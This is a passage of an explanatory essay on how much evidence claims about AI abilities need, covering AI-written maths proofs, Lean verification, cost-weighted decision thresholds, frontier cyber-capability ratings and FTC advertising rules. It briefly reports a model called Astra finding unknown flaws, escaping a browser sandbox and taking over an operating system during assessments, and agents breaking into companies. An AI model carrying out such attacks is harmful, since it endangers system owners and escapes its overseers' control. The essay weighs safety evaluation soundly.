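People helped throughout the search. OpenAI staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents over from other Millennium problems. They showed the agents a solution other agents had found to a related problem, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The staff started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had already solved two Millennium problems. The agents may have supplied all the mathematics, but the result is better evidence of what a company can do with thousands of agents and a skilled research team than of what a model does when somebody types in a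 question.

Its originality, which Lean can't check, is also in dispute. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they published it and says that the proofs differ significantly. It says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

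The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean code to check the result without having to trust OpenAI. The 166-page paper has been less useful. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct but could learn very little from it.

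Bastounis and his colleagues then compared the paper with the code and found that they didn't match. In one place, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and his colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

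Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore only slightly weakens the claim that AI solved the problem. It matters more to mathematicians who want to build on the paper's intermediate results, because they will have to check those results themselves.

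Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical writing into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent specialists from checking a particular paper. But it is a good reason not to rely only on an AI translator to check its own translation.

### 722 manuscripts at once

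On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

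Three withdrawals in 722 is an error rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If those main results correspond to the 372 problems, about 216 still depend on human readers for checking. Even if 95% of those 216 are right, mathematicians don't know which 11 or so are wrong.

Reading the manuscripts will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted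 them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first, which would have given mathematicians a smaller and more reliable set to start with.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the 372 problems are about 9% of the total. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower if many of the proofs turn out to be wrong. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model wrote some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against expert opinion. If so, the 9% partly measures how well the model chooses questions it can answer. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

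International Business Times also reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted, has not endorsed the findings. Well over a hundred of the results have Lean proofs, so for now the release is strong evidence that the model can solve many open problems, but weak evidence for any particular result without a Lean proof.

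### A proof checked in a day

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the Millennium problems. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians had verified the steps with several proof checkers by the next day.

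According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem stated in Alpöge's code matched the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then certified both the statement and the proof. Their certificate contradicts the report in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

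Two other claims became public at the same time. Mathematicians are still reading Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper on a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked it. How quickly a claim was checked depended on whether the release included something a computer could check from beginning to end, and had little to do with the importance of the problem.

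Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the Riemann proof yet. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he knew well. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps in areas where he says he isn't yet an expert. The result shows what a leading specialist can do with Claude, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch's tests, in which the models worked alone.

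### Six tests for a claim

The same questions come up in each of these cases. Did somebody set the problem and the rules beforehand? Is the result new? Has an independent judge checked it? What did it cost, and how much did people help? Would it work again? How many attempts failed?

Setting the problem beforehand stops a company from choosing one to suit its result. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, outside experts wrote ten research-level problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Success also needs to be defined in advance. Before Alpöge's proof, expert forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved in 2026 at 10%, according to Understanding AI. The proof settles that question if "solved" means that a proof exists and passes a formal check, but not if it means that the Clay Institute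 has awarded the prize. The institute hasn't decided whether its rules, written before modern AI, allow an award.

New results are harder to judge than answers to solved problems. Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, have known answers that graders can compare with a model's work, but open problems don't. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can verify a new proof instead. Nothing similar existed for the two AI-written research papers that reviewers rejected, and people can dispute reviewers' judgments.

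An independent judge also needs access to the work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium problem about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, a reasonable precaution after the withdrawals earlier that month. But until other people can read the proof, the claim shouldn't count in any measure of progress. Epoch AI applies a similar rule to another set of unsolved problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), the headline chart includes a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it, even if a computer has already accepted it.

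Costs are easy to understate because companies tend to report only what their successes cost. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), who read this as a cost per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. When Epoch tested Astra, the individual successes cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

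A single valid proof shows that a system solved a problem, but repeated attempts are needed to show how reliably it can do so. Astra's ten successes in ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 are much better evidence of its reliability than one success on problem 548, even though all three proofs are equally valid.

Failures matter most for measuring the speed of progress, because if OpenAI publishes twice as many solutions next year after trying twice as many problems, its success rate won't have changed. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve, arguing that this is how open science works. Publishing them would also let other researchers test the next model on problems that a known model has already attempted.

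## How much proof different decisions need

A mathematician can wait for a proof checker before believing that an AI system has solved a problem, because waiting does little harm. A company that suspects its new model could attack a power grid can't sensibly wait for an attack to confirm it. They need different amounts of proof because crediting a system with an ability it lacks and overlooking one it has rarely do equal harm.

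### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a system has some ability. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly assuming that it does, and *M* the cost of wrongly denying it. Someone who treats the ability as present has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who treats it as absent has an expected loss of *pM*. Treating the ability as present is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

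$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to put a new model behind strict security. If the model is harmless, the precautions waste 1 unit. If it's dangerous and the developer releases it unprotected, the damage is 99 units. The developer should therefore use strict security once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1/(1 + 99), or just 1%.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to replace its customer-service staff with an AI agent. If it replaces them and the agent can't do the job, the firm loses customers and has to rehire, which costs 4 units. If it keeps them and the agent could have done the job, the firm wastes 1 unit on wages. The firm should therefore replace its staff only if the probability that the agent can do the job is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. At a probability of 30%, the developer should assume that its model has the ability in question, but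 the firm should assume that its agent doesn't.

The rule covers only a choice between two options, but people can often find a better third one. If the firm tries the agent on a tenth of its customers, the loss from a failure falls from 4 units to about 0.4, and the threshold for starting the trial drops to 29%.

The same reasoning applies to claims about the speed of AI progress. If a government would lose far less by preparing for rapid progress than by being unprepared for it, ministers should start preparing long before anyone has proved that progress is rapid.

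### Acting on a danger nobody has proved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

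In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past attacks of this severity had all required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, but all three tests were easier than real attacks. The hacking puzzles followed prepared paths, the consistency test covered only web applications, and the simulated network had no defenders. OpenAI therefore considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

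Passing a test for a dangerous ability can justify precautions even if the model probably lacks the ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer takes precautions unless the probability that a model has the ability is below 1%. Before testing, the probability is 10%. Models with the ability pass the test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the probability falls to 0.8%, which is below the threshold. If it passes, the probability rises only to 26%, but that is far above the threshold.

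OpenAI also counts a refusal to answer as a success on some tests it uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology. It does this because the model might have known the answer, even though a customer would count the refusal as a failure.

Precautionary labels are a poor record of how fast AI is improving. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor scored 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily explain. The new label didn't require a large jump in ability. But Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the model "hits 'high'", which sounds like a finding rather than a precaution.

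### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and started monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws, which it is unlikely to have learned from its training data. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a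 well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later with stronger protections.

OpenAI gave the High label because it couldn't rule out the ability, and the Critical label because it had seen the ability demonstrated. The nearly seven months between the labels therefore don't measure how long AI took to get from one level to the other.

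Precautions also have downsides, so *F* is never zero. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some of those affected are defenders who want to use Astra to find flaws before attackers do.

### Known and novel weapons

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High level covers models that could help people with basic training make known weapons. The Critical level includes models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new weapon, which OpenAI says could kill millions. Anthropic also separates known from novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

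Under this rule, a worse danger justifies light precautions on weaker evidence, but not necessarily burdensome ones. If a novel weapon would do ten times as much damage, *M* rises from 99 to 990 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. But developers may also respond more drastically to a worse danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If halting is ten times as burdensome as ordinary precautions, *F* rises from 1 to 10 and the threshold returns to 1%.

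### When models pass every test

Developers can use a test to clear a model only while models without the dangerous ability still tend to fail it. Suppose the test in the earlier example becomes saturated, and models pass 95% of the time whether or not they have the ability. A pass then leaves the probability unchanged at 10%, which is still ten times the threshold.

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of research ability in earlier models that the company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, and they knew the job well, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company surveys its own employees about its product.

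Harder tests would help for a while, but they take a lot of work to prepare. If testers wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and timed two people on each, they would need 3,200 hours of skilled work before testing any models. By the time they finished, new models might pass those tasks too. Experiments with people take months and can still leave too much uncertainty. For example, the wet-lab trial found no benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but couldn't rule out a substantial one.

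In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked for tests that could rule dangers in as well as out. These tests would be so demanding that a strong result would be compelling evidence of a serious risk. The expert assessments of Astra were close to this. But a weak result on such a test doesn't necessarily prove safety. If Astra had failed to break into the browser, it might still have succeeded with a better harness or another week.

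A developer's safety team should also read uncertain results differently from a customer. Under METR's usual scoring, the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. A customer planning to rely on the model should give more weight to the lower figure, and the safety team should give more weight to the higher one.

### What an advertiser has to prove

United States law puts the burden of proof for advertising claims on the seller. Under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement (1984), advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence needed depends on several factors, including the consequences of a false claim and the benefits of a true one, which are close to *F* and *M*. The FTC also considers the cost of gathering the evidence and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. It doesn't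 turn these factors into a probability. A company can break the law even if its claim later proves true, if it didn't have adequate evidence when it made the claim.

In 2025 the FTC applied this requirement to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, but Workado had never tested the tool on that.

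The students had published test results for the model on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written part. When the FTC announced the case, it gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53% and called it no better than a coin toss, which confuses overall accuracy with the share of AI-written text recognised. If both figures came from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the tool would have classified about 96% of the human text correctly, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it.

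One accuracy figure isn't enough to judge how much to trust a tool that detects AI writing, because different customers would care about different errors. A marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be noticed would get little help from a tool that misses almost half of it. A teacher might worry more about falsely accusing honest students. Even if the tool were right about 96% of human writing, it would wrongly flag about 40 of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

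Workado settled, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that Workado must have evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" and describe it on its website. Timeliness matters especially for AI, since a test of last year's model may be little help in judging the one on sale today. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), noted that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing, but would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

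### Why medicine needs more than accurate answers

For health claims, the FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A high score on stored cases, such as old scans with known diagnoses, doesn't show that patients will benefit. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which matched the accuracy measured on cases that experts had labelled. A researcher interviewed for the paper also found that multiple-choice medical tests didn't reflect how clinics work.

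One reason is that the mix of patients changes. Suppose a collection of 1,000 scans contains 500 with a disease and 500 without, and a tool classifies 90% of each group correctly. It raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are correct. A clinic then uses it to screen 1,000 people, only 10 of whom have the disease. The tool flags 9 of them, along with 99 healthy people. It still classifies 90% of the people correctly, but only 8% of its alarms are correct.

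A correct alarm helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it and the treatment works. So *p* in the rule should be the probability that patients do better with the tool, which can be low even when the tool reads scans almost perfectly. A clinical trial can test this directly by randomly assigning patients or clinics to use the tool or not, then comparing patients' health.

If the tool works, some patients miss its benefits while researchers run the trial, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends. These are good reasons to run trials faster, and to accept less evidence when mistakes are easy to catch, as with a tool that drafts appointment letters. But they are a weak reason to trust tests on stored cases when a missed tumour could kill somebody.

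### The compass and the certificate

Researchers can usually decide with much less proof. If two training methods cost about the same and choosing the wrong one wastes a similar amount of time either way, *F* equals *M* and the threshold is 50%, so even a noisy benchmark is useful if it is right somewhat more often than wrong.

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark used as a compass has to show researchers which direction is better, while one used as a certificate has to show that a system is good enough to trust. Koyejo thinks much of the argument about benchmarks comes from confusing the two. He cites a 2019 study in which researchers built a fresh version of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order, so the old scores still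 showed which models were better even though they overstated how well the models would do on new images. Koyejo warns that the order won't always hold, because some developers train for a test more than others do.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in September 2024. All used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research, a better score could be enough; one interviewee said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People working on products and policy usually wanted more evidence, and one said they had never seen a company decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

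In the interviews, a very bad benchmark score could end a project, but a good one rarely settled whether to use a model. That makes sense if the benchmark tests something necessary but not sufficient, as OpenAI's security tests do. The interviews covered a small American sample and took place before agents became common. Koyejo was one of the researchers, so his essay isn't independent support for the findings.

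Koyejo also points out that different mistakes harm different people. A researcher who misreads a compass mostly loses their own time. A bad certificate mostly harms users, who had no say in the testing. Companies buying software can protect themselves with a pilot. Regulators often have to decide before a system is in use, while developers have a strong incentive to train towards whatever test the regulators require. Certificates exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo thinks nobody has yet built a general one for AI systems that do many different jobs.

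### Disputes about the costs

The rule is exact, but people can only estimate its inputs. Suppose two people agree that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that precautions would mean a loss of 1 unit. One thinks a disaster would mean a loss of 99 units, and the other thinks 2. Their thresholds for taking precautions are 1% and 33%, so they disagree about what to do even though they agree about the evidence, and more testing might never settle the disagreement.

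They may not need exact values for *M* and *F*, though. At a probability of 20%, precautions are worthwhile whenever *M* is more than four times *F*, and people with very different estimates of *M* can often agree on that. The decision is harder when somebody claims that the possible damage is practically unlimited, because the probability needed to justify precautions then falls to almost zero, and no test result could justify going without them. It is sensible to match the precautions to the probability, starting with light ones such as monitoring and reserving a halt for stronger evidence.

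A more serious problem is that the people who choose the threshold don't bear all the losses. In the first example, a disaster causes a loss of 99 units. If the developer would bear only 5 of those and the public the rest, a developer that counts only its own losses will act at 17% instead of 1%. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. When OpenAI released Astra, it had both specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It may have been correct, but it had a large financial interest in that judgment.

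The thresholds are also vague enough that this interest could affect how they are applied. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level for biology doesn't specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem if they had enough access and could publish without the developer's approval. Governments could also set the thresholds themselves, but they would face the same disputes about cost.

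### Moving the goalposts

If every decision can have its own standard, people can change the standard whenever they dislike a result. A sceptic can dismiss each new success by demanding a harder test. A company can advertise a benchmark score as proof of what its model can do, then call the same kind of score inconclusive when it would trigger a safety rule.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle it in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded human experts came a year later. The results were far below the original Critical level, which required a model to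 be able to convince almost anyone, but they make having no threshold for persuasion harder to defend.

The best protection is to publish the criteria in advance. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra in August 2026 matches the one it published 16 months earlier, so OpenAI can't have invented the definition to suit the model. But the framework doesn't give details of the tests, and OpenAI built one of its tests for Astra after the model got a perfect score on another. It had a good reason, since the earlier test might have been contaminated. Still, criteria published in advance are much more convincing if they name the test, the score that would count, and what the developer will do if a model reaches it.

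People sometimes have good reasons to change a standard. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real companies gave developers reason to raise their estimates of *M*, and better safeguards could lower *F* by interrupting fewer legitimate users. A developer that changes a threshold can publish the old and new estimates and apply the new threshold to its earlier models as well as its next one.
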